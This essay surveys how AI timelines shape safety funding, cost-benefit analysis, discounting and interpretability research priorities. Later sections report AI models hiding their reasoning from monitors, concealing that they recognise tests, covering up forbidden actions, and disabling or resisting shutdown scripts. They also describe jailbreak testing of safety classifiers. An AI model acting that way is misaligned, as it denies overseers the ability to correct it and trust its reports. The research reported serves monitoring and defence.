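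A funder nearly certain of the medium timeline would gain about 40% by learning that the short one was right. One who made the opposite mistake would gain about 20% by correcting it. In the worked example for the main model, the figures were 35% and 20%. But in discussing the full results, Cook writes that the gains are greater for people wrongly confident in short timelines, and greatest when safety is hard. So it's unclear from his results which mistake is worse.

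A funder gained almost nothing from a new spending schedule if her credence in the short timeline changed by less than 10 percentage points. With equal credence in both timelines, her median would be 2030. Raising her credence in the short timeline to 75% brings the median forward only to 2028, and lowering it to 25% moves the median back to 2033.

Cook was less confident in these results than in the earlier ones. They suggest that finding out whether AGI is five or fifteen years away would be very valuable, and that refining an estimate by a year or two would be much less so. Cook added that the community was spending too slowly even for the medium timeline, so a donor could push for faster spending without first determining how far away AGI is.

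### Objections to a single best schedule

The economist Philip Trammell thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. But a funder who controls only part of it has to consider what other donors and AI companies will do, including how they will respond to her. This makes the problem a game between several players, which quickly becomes too hard to solve as a modeller adds detail. Trammell's own simpler models treat the problem as a game, and he said this was partly why their conclusions differ from Cook and Corlouer's.

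Cook replied that he had started the project with a narrower field in mind, one with roughly a single large funder. He conceded that assuming a single funder fits AI safety as a whole less well, but guessed that it was good enough because the funders share a goal and their work hardly changes what AI companies do. The number of donors has grown since then, which makes the assumption harder to defend. Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, decided in December 2025 to give more that year because he expected other donors' money to make his own less useful later, a reason that a single funder would not have.

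Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. One was that the value of money after a warning depended on the unit of currency. Cook had given research spending an exponent of 0.3 before a warning and 0.05 after it, so that money spent after the warning would buy less. For $200 million measured in millions, 200^0.3 is 4.9 and 200^0.05 is 1.3, so the later money buys less. Measured in billions, 0.2^0.3 is 0.62 and 0.2^0.05 is 0.92, so it buys more. Cook answered that the main results include no spending after a warning, and that the error wouldn't reverse the effect for amounts in the thousands of millions. He planned to use the same exponent throughout and add a multiplier.

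Another reader felt that spending so much faster would be a terrible idea, and that the model must therefore be missing something. The model assumes an endless supply of projects, each slightly worse than the last. But funders might already be paying for every project that seems good, and lavish spending could damage the community's reputation. If so, the best rate could be well below 35% even for someone with a very short timeline.

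Cook and Corlouer built a second model in which the community can build up its capacity, such as skills, people and trust, or use it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. With a median arrival date of 2030, the community should use up 5 to 10% of its capacity each year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it should use up no more than about 3%. So this model, like Dickens's labour version, favours field-building when the horizon is long. Direct work peaks after the most likely arrival date, which one reader found so odd that it might count against the whole model.

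Cook and Corlouer explain that the community's capacity keeps growing faster than the probability of AGI falls. If capacity grows by 20% a year and the yearly chance of AGI arriving falls by 5%, direct work done a year later is 5% less likely to come at the right time, but the community has 20% more capacity to do it. This makes the result less surprising. However, the result depends on capacity growing steadily by at least 20% a year.

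### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder gets nothing from money she still has when AGI arrives. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson questioned this assumption in a 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and AI therefore improves extremely fast. By then, investments in AI might have grown 10- to 100-fold, and donors could hire AI workers instead of competing for scarce people. In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of her current budget before the end of 2029.

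Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, put the figure at 30 to 50%. Spread over the nearly three and a half years to the end of 2029, that is about 9 to 15% of the current budget a year, which is within Cook and Corlouer's range. By the same calculation, MacAskill's 5% is about 1.5% a year.

Much of the gap comes from differences in how fast returns diminish. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, ten times as much money buys only twice as much research in a year, and a hundred times as much buys four times. With the exponent of 0.05 he used for the period after a warning, ten times the money buys just 12% more. Cook and Corlouer expected that by then only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, could do useful research. If AI workers can do it instead, a donor could put far more money to use at once, and saving looks much better.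 But MacAskill worries that giving money away well might require learning from real-world experience, which extra AI workers couldn't speed up.

Carol N's main objection is that other donors will get richer too. In her example, a donor could give $1 billion now and provide half of the year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion, but other donors' AI stocks will also have grown, and those donors will be giving $1 trillion a year. The donor would then provide only 1% of the funding and, if returns are logarithmic, have less influence. Carol N also argues that new organisations need several years to learn and earn trust, so early grants create better opportunities for later ones.

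A commenter on Carol N's post quoted Mowshowitz, who called saving "a really bad bet" because by the time the donor spends the money, humanity may already have lost or funding may be abundant. Carol N replied that MacAskill sees huge differences in value between the futures in which humanity survives, which makes money more useful after the greatest danger of extinction has passed. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that this argument for saving is weaker for small donors.

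Cook now leans towards spending. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a discussion from February 2025, he guessed that capital most likely won't be useful after AGI and that donors should give more aggressively. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* argues that a chance of early AGI should also move funders of near-term causes slightly towards projects that help immediately. Jackson Wagner objected that a funder who expects AGI very soon should try to influence the transition, and that spending everything on quick welfare gains instead "almost seems like parody".

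High investment returns aren't guaranteed either. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Because many safety funders hold AI shares, a crash would cut their budgets. It would probably also mean slower AI progress, so funders would have the least money in the cases where slow projects have time to finish. A funder who plans to fund those projects later should keep some of her savings out of AI companies.

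### Spending computing power instead of money

An AI company can also choose when to spend computing power on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. A regulator can move computing power to safety, as long as customers lose no more than about two months' worth of services.

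Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early in the 18-month period, lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When Gan assumed a starting risk of 25%, it fell to 14%. Both changes cut the cumulative hazard, the total danger added up over the period, by about half. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improved the result by less than one percentage point. These figures depend on Gan's scenario and aren't forecasts.

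Early safety work is better in the model partly because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month. Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of the company's computing power used for safety, not the amount. Since the company's total computing power doubles every six months, the same share is eight times as much computing power at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning. If learning depended on the amount instead, the case for early safety work would be weaker.

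## Cost-benefit analyses that count different periods

A donor can only choose how fast to spend the money she has, but a government can raise more. Government analysts often use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on a safety programme. They have to choose an appraisal period and whose benefits to count. An analysis limited to people alive today covers a lifetime at most, while one that includes all future generations has no natural end.

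Analysts usually value safety by what people will pay for it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million for each death avoided. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies use figures of around $10 million, based mainly on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

### Safety spending for people alive today

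Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the $10 million value of a life to the danger that AI kills everyone. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per head. If the danger comes within twenty years, it could be worth paying 5% of GDP every year to remove it. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

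Real spending would remove only part of the danger, so Jones built a model in which society spends a share of its income, s, on safety every year for T years. At the end of that time humanity either survives or dies out. The chance of extinction is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and ξ is the share of that fraction that one full year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, money can remove half of it, and a year's GDP removes half of that half. Only people alive today count.

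| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

When the danger is closer, yearly spending rises slightly but total spending falls, from about two years' GDP if the danger is 20 years away to less than one year's GDP if it is 5 years away. Counting one future generation, as large as today's population, triples the value at stake and nearly doubles the spending. The extra money lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%, because the baseline spending already removes most of the risk that money can remove.

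Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $10 million Jones assigns to a life. Spending 15.8% of consumption for ten years would cost the average American about $88,000. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at that value. Jones seems to have compared the value of the lives saved with one year of spending instead of ten. His opening calculation, with 5% of GDP spread over twenty years, doesn't have this problem.

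If we count all ten years of costs and keep the other baseline inputs, the best spending for people alive today is zero. If we also count one future generation, it is just under 3% of GDP a year. So at a 1% risk, whether to spend anything depends on whether we count future generations. Once the risk is above about 2.4%, spending is worthwhile even if we count only people alive today, and at 5% the best rate for them is about 8% of GDP. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10%, depending on the question. The simulations use the same equation, so they probably overstate the case for spending too.

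Jones also had to guess how much risk the spending would remove. In his baseline, spending 1% of US GDP for a year, or about $280 billion, removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. That may be far too pessimistic for the first few billion dollars, when the best projects are still unfunded.

### A package of specific measures

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, expect about 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline implies. They look at catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They take Ord's estimates of the risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war over the next century, spread them evenly across it, and get a risk of about 1.85% for the next decade. On that estimate, an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

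Their package includes better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
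2. Across 330 million Americans, that is about 181,500 lives saved on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test by a wide margin, even without counting future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious inputs. With the figures they find more reasonable (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are about 20 times the costs.

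With the cautious inputs, the package still breaks even at a 7% discount rate if the benefit takes 17 years to arrive, and at 3% if it takes 39. A government that counts only the first five years of results would reject the package on the same inputs, because they place the whole benefit in year ten.

The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to picture many worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This judgement has not been tested by measurement, and it covers the whole package, of which AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs. On the cautious inputs, the AI portion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A small chance of success is therefore enough to justify the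 AI spending, except to someone who thinks that AI safety research does nothing or makes things worse.

The assumption that risk is spread evenly over time may also be wrong for AI. If most of the danger comes in the next ten years, as short timelines suggest, the decade's risk is higher than 1.85% and the package has more risk to reduce. If the danger comes later, a ten-year analysis leaves out much of the benefit of early research.

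The result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on which countries' people it counts as well as which period it covers. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the programme would cost too much for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid basing their argument on the value of future generations. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, they reason, governments should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would throw out any government that tried. They also think such a policy would make people only slightly safer than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, because the best projects pass either way and later ones have less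 risk left to remove. In their example, two measures against engineered pathogens each halve the remaining risk. If it starts at 1%, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

### The cost of delaying AI

People alive today have good reason to pay for safety work, but a long delay is much less attractive to them. If superintelligence could cure ageing, anyone who died during the delay would miss the cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

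Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, an immediate launch beats never launching as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the medical promise. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

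Waiting for safer AI might be better than either choice. In the model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%. That is a relative improvement of 2.5%, which nearly cancels the loss from deaths, so the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting one year raises the chance from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%, and the best delay is over nine years.

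The first three rows below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last row illustrates what changes if the only aim is for humanity to survive, so that future generations get to exist. It assumes a 0.1% chance each year that some other disaster destroys humanity before the launch, and no chance afterwards.

| What counts, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | Best delay at 20% starting risk | At 50% | At 80% |
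|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Humanity's survival only | About 29 years | About 38 years | About 42 years |

At a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to nearly three decades. Individual deaths during the wait no longer count in the last row, so the only downside of waiting is the small yearly chance of another disaster. Bostrom left this perspective for future work, but he notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. He warns that anyone choosing a date must weigh factors that his paper leaves out.

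Discounting normally favours quick results, but in this model it favours waiting, because most of the benefit of superintelligence is spread over the coming centuries. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the only alternative is never to launch, the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% without discounting to about 44% at a 3% rate and about 26% at 7%. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the effect can reverse, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

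Many people would also reject the premise that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. His main figures assume that ordinary medicine doesn't improve much in the meantime. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) similarly showed that, in an earlier model of Jones's, economic growth from sources other than AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

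Faster safety research is valuable whether we count all future people or only those alive today. If the risk starts at 50%, Bostrom's best delay falls from 9.4 years to 3.9 when safety work halves the risk every year instead of cutting it by a tenth. People alive today would then get safer AI and get it sooner. A treaty that stops AI for a generation could be very valuable if we count all future people but harmful if we count only the living. For many of his settings, Bostrom favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he says a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

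### Whether the distant future changes the answer

Counting every future generation does not necessarily make preventing extinction almost infinitely important. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) showed this using a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and humanity has a chance r of dying out in each century.

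Someone who cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century for certain, the next with probability 1 − r, the one after with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Over H centuries, that adds up to v[1 − (1 − r)^H]/r. Multiplying the two gives

gain = fr × v[1 − (1 − r)^H]/r = fv[1 − (1 − r)^H]

The gain never exceeds fv, however large H is. A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth at most a tenth of the value of one century. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity probably won't survive to enjoy most of the future that the project saves.

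| Centuries counted | Gain if risk stays at 20% | Gain if risk falls to 0.1% after this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2fv | 0.2fv |
| 5 | 0.67fv | 1.0fv |
| 50 | 1.0fv | 9.8fv |
| No limit | 1.0fv | 200fv |

In the model, halving a 20% risk is worth ten times as much as halving a 2% risk over a single century, but the two are worth the same over an unlimited period. Halving the higher risk prevents more danger now, but if that risk never falls afterward, the future being protected is also likely to be shorter.

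Thorstad tried several ways to make the value larger. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth half a century. If the project instead cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century, it is worth about 0.56 of a century. Both values are far below the enormous ones people often claim for preventing extinction.

The main reply is that humanity may be passing through a short dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, surviving this century gives humanity an average of about a thousand more centuries, and the gain rises from fv to 200fv, as shown in the last column of the table.

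However, the danger has to end soon. In his later *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates that removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 centuries if it lasts ten, and about 0.1 of a century if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

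Sagan and Ord hope that the risk will fall as humanity becomes wiser, but Thorstad thinks this idea is too vague to justify expecting such a large drop. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the risk will fall because richer societies will spend more on safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that every country would prefer to let others pay for safety.

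The reason most relevant to AI safety is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that can manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this argument but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. If transformative AI arrives within a few decades and gives humanity lasting safety, the dangerous period will be shorter than a century. But advanced AI might also lead to new weapons that keep the risk high.

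The reply can matter even to a person who isn't confident in it. If she gives a 10% chance to the case worth 200fv and 90% to the case worth fv, the expected value is about 21fv. With only a 1% chance of the larger value, it is still about 3fv. Some philosophers distrust decisions that rest on small chances of enormous gains, and they would give the 200fv case less weight than its probability suggests.

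None of this weakens the case for reducing the risk for the sake of people alive today. Over one century, the gain is 0.2fv whether or not the risk falls later. Even a project that removes 1% of a 20% risk is worth 0.002 of a century, or about ten weeks of life for all of humanity. Thorstad's challenge applies to projects that are worth their cost only if later centuries are counted.

### Official discount rates

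The official US discount rate comes from Circular A-4, which has changed with the administration. In 2023 the Biden administration set a single rate of 2%. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 then restored the 2003 version, with rates of 3% and 7%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

British officials follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which the Treasury last updated on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. Until then, the main discount rate was 3.5%. One percentage point of that was for the chance of a catastrophe, so officials gave later benefits less weight partly because a disaster might wipe them out. This assumption is awkward in an analysis of work that tries to prevent such disasters.

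The change followed an independent review by the economists Freeman and Groom (2026), *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They recommended a discount rate of 3% for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. For projects that act as social insurance by protecting the whole of society against severe losses, they recommended starting at 1.5%. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe would seem to qualify for the same reason. The University of York (2026) announced that the government has adopted the 3% headline rate.

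The table shows how many times smaller a benefit becomes when it arrives later.

| Rate | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 2.0 | 29 | 870 |
| US, 3% | 1.3 | 4.4 | 19 |
| US from 2023 until the executive order, 2% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| UK review, standard projects | 1.3 | 4.0 | 13 |
| UK review, social insurance | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

For work that pays off within ten years, the discount rate makes little difference. Lowering it from 7% to 2% raises the value of a benefit in year ten by about 60%, whereas Shulman and Thornley's two sets of inputs give values that differ by a factor of about twelve. Over a century, the rate can easily determine whether the work looks worthwhile, because a benefit a century away is worth about 300 times as much at the UK review's social-insurance rate as at 7%.

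A five-year cut-off would reduce the value given to later benefits more than any of these rates, because it excludes them entirely. Freeman and Groom recommend rates for the first 125 years, and for anything later they want analysts to assess the effect on people's welfare directly.

Benefits that analysts leave out can matter even more. Imagine a rule that makes AI companies test their models before release. It costs $1 billion a year for ten years and prevents $800 million of fraud each year. The rule fails a cost-benefit test at any discount rate, because its costs exceed its measured benefits every year. At 7%, the shortfall is about $1.4 billion in today's money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the rule would make up that shortfall if it also lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 460,000. An analyst who leaves out this benefit because she can't measure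 it in effect values it at zero. She could instead report the break-even figure and let the minister judge whether the rule is likely to reach it.

### Which interventions need a long period

A fraud filter passes or fails a cost-benefit test on its results in the first few years, so a longer period hardly affects it. Technical safety research, model testing and rules that lower the risk of catastrophe this decade can pass over ten years even if the analysis counts only people alive today, provided that the risk is at least around one percent and the work has a small but real chance of reducing it. Counting future generations makes these projects look better, but a government that already funds them wouldn't need that argument.

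The estimated value of field-building depends more on when the analyst stops counting than on which official discount rate they use. If a student will start research in eight years and then work for forty, her career is worth about 8 or 18 years of work done now, depending on which of the two US rates is applied. If the analyst stops counting after ten years, it is worth only 1 to 1.5 years. These figures leave out the chance that transformative AI arrives first. Training that leads to a safety job within months can pass a cost-benefit test even over a ten-year period.

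Refuges, large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, are the clearest example of an intervention that needs a very long planning horizon. A refuge for 10,000 people would save 10,000 lives if a catastrophe came, and on Shulman and Thornley's estimates there is a 1.85% chance of that in the next decade. At $7 million a life, the expected benefit is $1.3 billion, or about $660 million after ten years' discounting at 7%. Spending the money on prevention would almost certainly do more good for people alive today, but the 10,000 survivors could allow humanity to continue for many generations when it would otherwise have died out.

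Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide how much that is worth. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The same approach could justify funding work on the quality of the long-run future, which would mostly benefit people not yet born. It would be much harder to apply to a delay of several decades, because the people who agreed to the delay might have to give up their own chance of a longer life.

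## Strategy documents of safety research organisations

Research teams rarely publish cost-benefit analyses of their plans, but some explain why their plans changed. Anthropic's interpretability team did so on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how neural networks work, but over the past year has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

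### From full understanding to monitoring

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Under the older plan, the team tried to break activations into components that people can interpret, then describe how these combine to produce the model's behaviour. That plan also had a deadline. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about succeeding at interpretability "before models reach an overwhelming level of power", and set 2027 as the target for reliably detecting most problems in a model.

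The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding out why unwanted behaviour happened. It also does some basic science on how models think and how training shapes them.

Lindsey's main reasons concern models that already exist. Companies often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out.

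Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one translation method in May, the natural language autoencoder. It starts with two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

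Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used these descriptions to find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey thinks they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

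A team with an 18-month horizon would have had much less to work on before these tools existed. The tools' success was therefore a reason to change plans, even for someone whose AI timeline had stayed the same.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change with a much longer horizon. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they want their work to pay off within about ten years. They particularly value work that pays off in two to five years, because they think AGI could arrive that soon and that the cases where it does are the most important to influence.

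The team gave up on complete reverse-engineering and did much less work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few components, in the hope that people can interpret each component. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to make the rebuilt activations more accurate, and later found it hard to say what the extra accuracy was good for. They learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still think the method is useful for discovering things in a model that nobody was looking for.

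Instead, the team chooses problems that matter for making AGI go well and measures progress on a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, but only because it had become good at recognising tests. When Lindsey's group at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little else about the model's internals, and the best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts.

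Some of the new work doesn't look inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut down its computer before it had finished solving a set of maths problems. From the model's written reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so confusion doesn't explain every model's behaviour.

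Nanda and colleagues would favour much the same approach if AGI were 20 years away, because they think research moves faster when it gets frequent feedback. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if there is no evidence that it is.

Testing research directions quickly could help on any planning horizon. Suppose 1 in 20 directions is good. A researcher who spends two weeks on each can try 26 in a year and has about a 74% chance of finding at least one good direction, while a researcher who spends six months on each has about a 10% chance. This rough calculation assumes that two weeks is long enough to recognise a good direction. If the best directions show no results for six months, the faster researcher will abandon them all. Nanda and colleagues accept that some fields, such as the design of new kinds of network, need longer trials.

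The difference between Google's horizon and Anthropic's matters a great deal on short forecasts. If work becomes useless once AI is more competent than any human expert, Kokotajlo's November forecast gives an 18-month project at most a 61% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project less than 4%. Erdil's forecast gives them about 85% and 35%. Someone with Kokotajlo's views would therefore want to fund very little that a ten-year limit excludes.

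### The case for the older aim

Richard Ngo, a critic of the pragmatic turn, argued in the comments that asking how research will lead to results steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. He also complained that much of the field now aims at small reductions in risk and no longer tries to solve the problem.

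One person replied that the vast majority of progress comes from such small steps. Another pointed out that the curiosity Ngo praised had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so helped to create the danger. The Google team concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some of the field should do it. The team claims only that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a pragmatic one, since most people in the field already prefer to follow their curiosity.

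Leo Gao defends full understanding more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model, and that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler descriptions that stay faithful to the network. His recent work involves training networks with far fewer connections, which makes their circuits easier to trace.

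This argument is strongest for a model that hides its intentions, because its behaviour and its written reasoning may both mislead. Accepting the argument doesn't require a long planning horizon. Someone could agree with Gao about the benefits and still doubt that the work will be ready for the models that matter. Full understanding may also be beyond any person, since a large model contains far more detail than one human can hold in mind.

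Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks interpreting neural networks may be much easier than most of the field assumed. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image-recognition network, a famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of this to ordinary design flaws and weak tools. When he retrained the network with modern improvements, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

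Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses have one main job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an earlier model. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from enough to explain how billions of connections combine to produce a plan.

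If Cammarata is right, the two companies may have overestimated how long full understanding would take to yield benefits. A team with a horizon of a few years could then return to the older aim without changing its forecast.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps. It agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but also treats the ambition to understand the whole network as important. It proposes training AI systems to do the interpreting, much as the natural language autoencoder does. Such a tool can be useful within months and still improve as developers use more computing power, so a funder wouldn't have to choose between quick and lasting results.

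### Goals with target dates

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of company-wide safety goals with target dates. One goal concerned jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give forbidden help. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It pays outsiders to look for ways around these classifiers through a bug bounty.

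According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal on 19 February of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method, probably automated, that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. The company had a technical approach in mind but still had research to do, so it was moderately confident of success. Staff would judge the result by writing a report comparing the internal findings with the bounty's.

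Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between April and September on its biological-weapons classifiers. The company declared the goal complete on 6 October, 87 days early, and removed it from the Roadmap two weeks later. The original goal had also covered chemical weapons.

The record is useful because Anthropic wrote down the date and the test in advance. But the company judged its own results, and finding more jailbreaks makes people safer only if someone fixes the weaknesses. The goal also suited a ten-month deadline unusually well, since the bounty provided something to measure against. Nobody could write a similar test for a theory of how AI systems form goals, so a list of dated targets will tend to leave such work out, regardless of the timelines the organisation expects.

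Anthropic has since added a policy goal to the Roadmap. On 19 October it said it would publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company reasoned that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough unless the pace of research is also addressed. Writing the framework takes three months, but any law based on it would take much longer.

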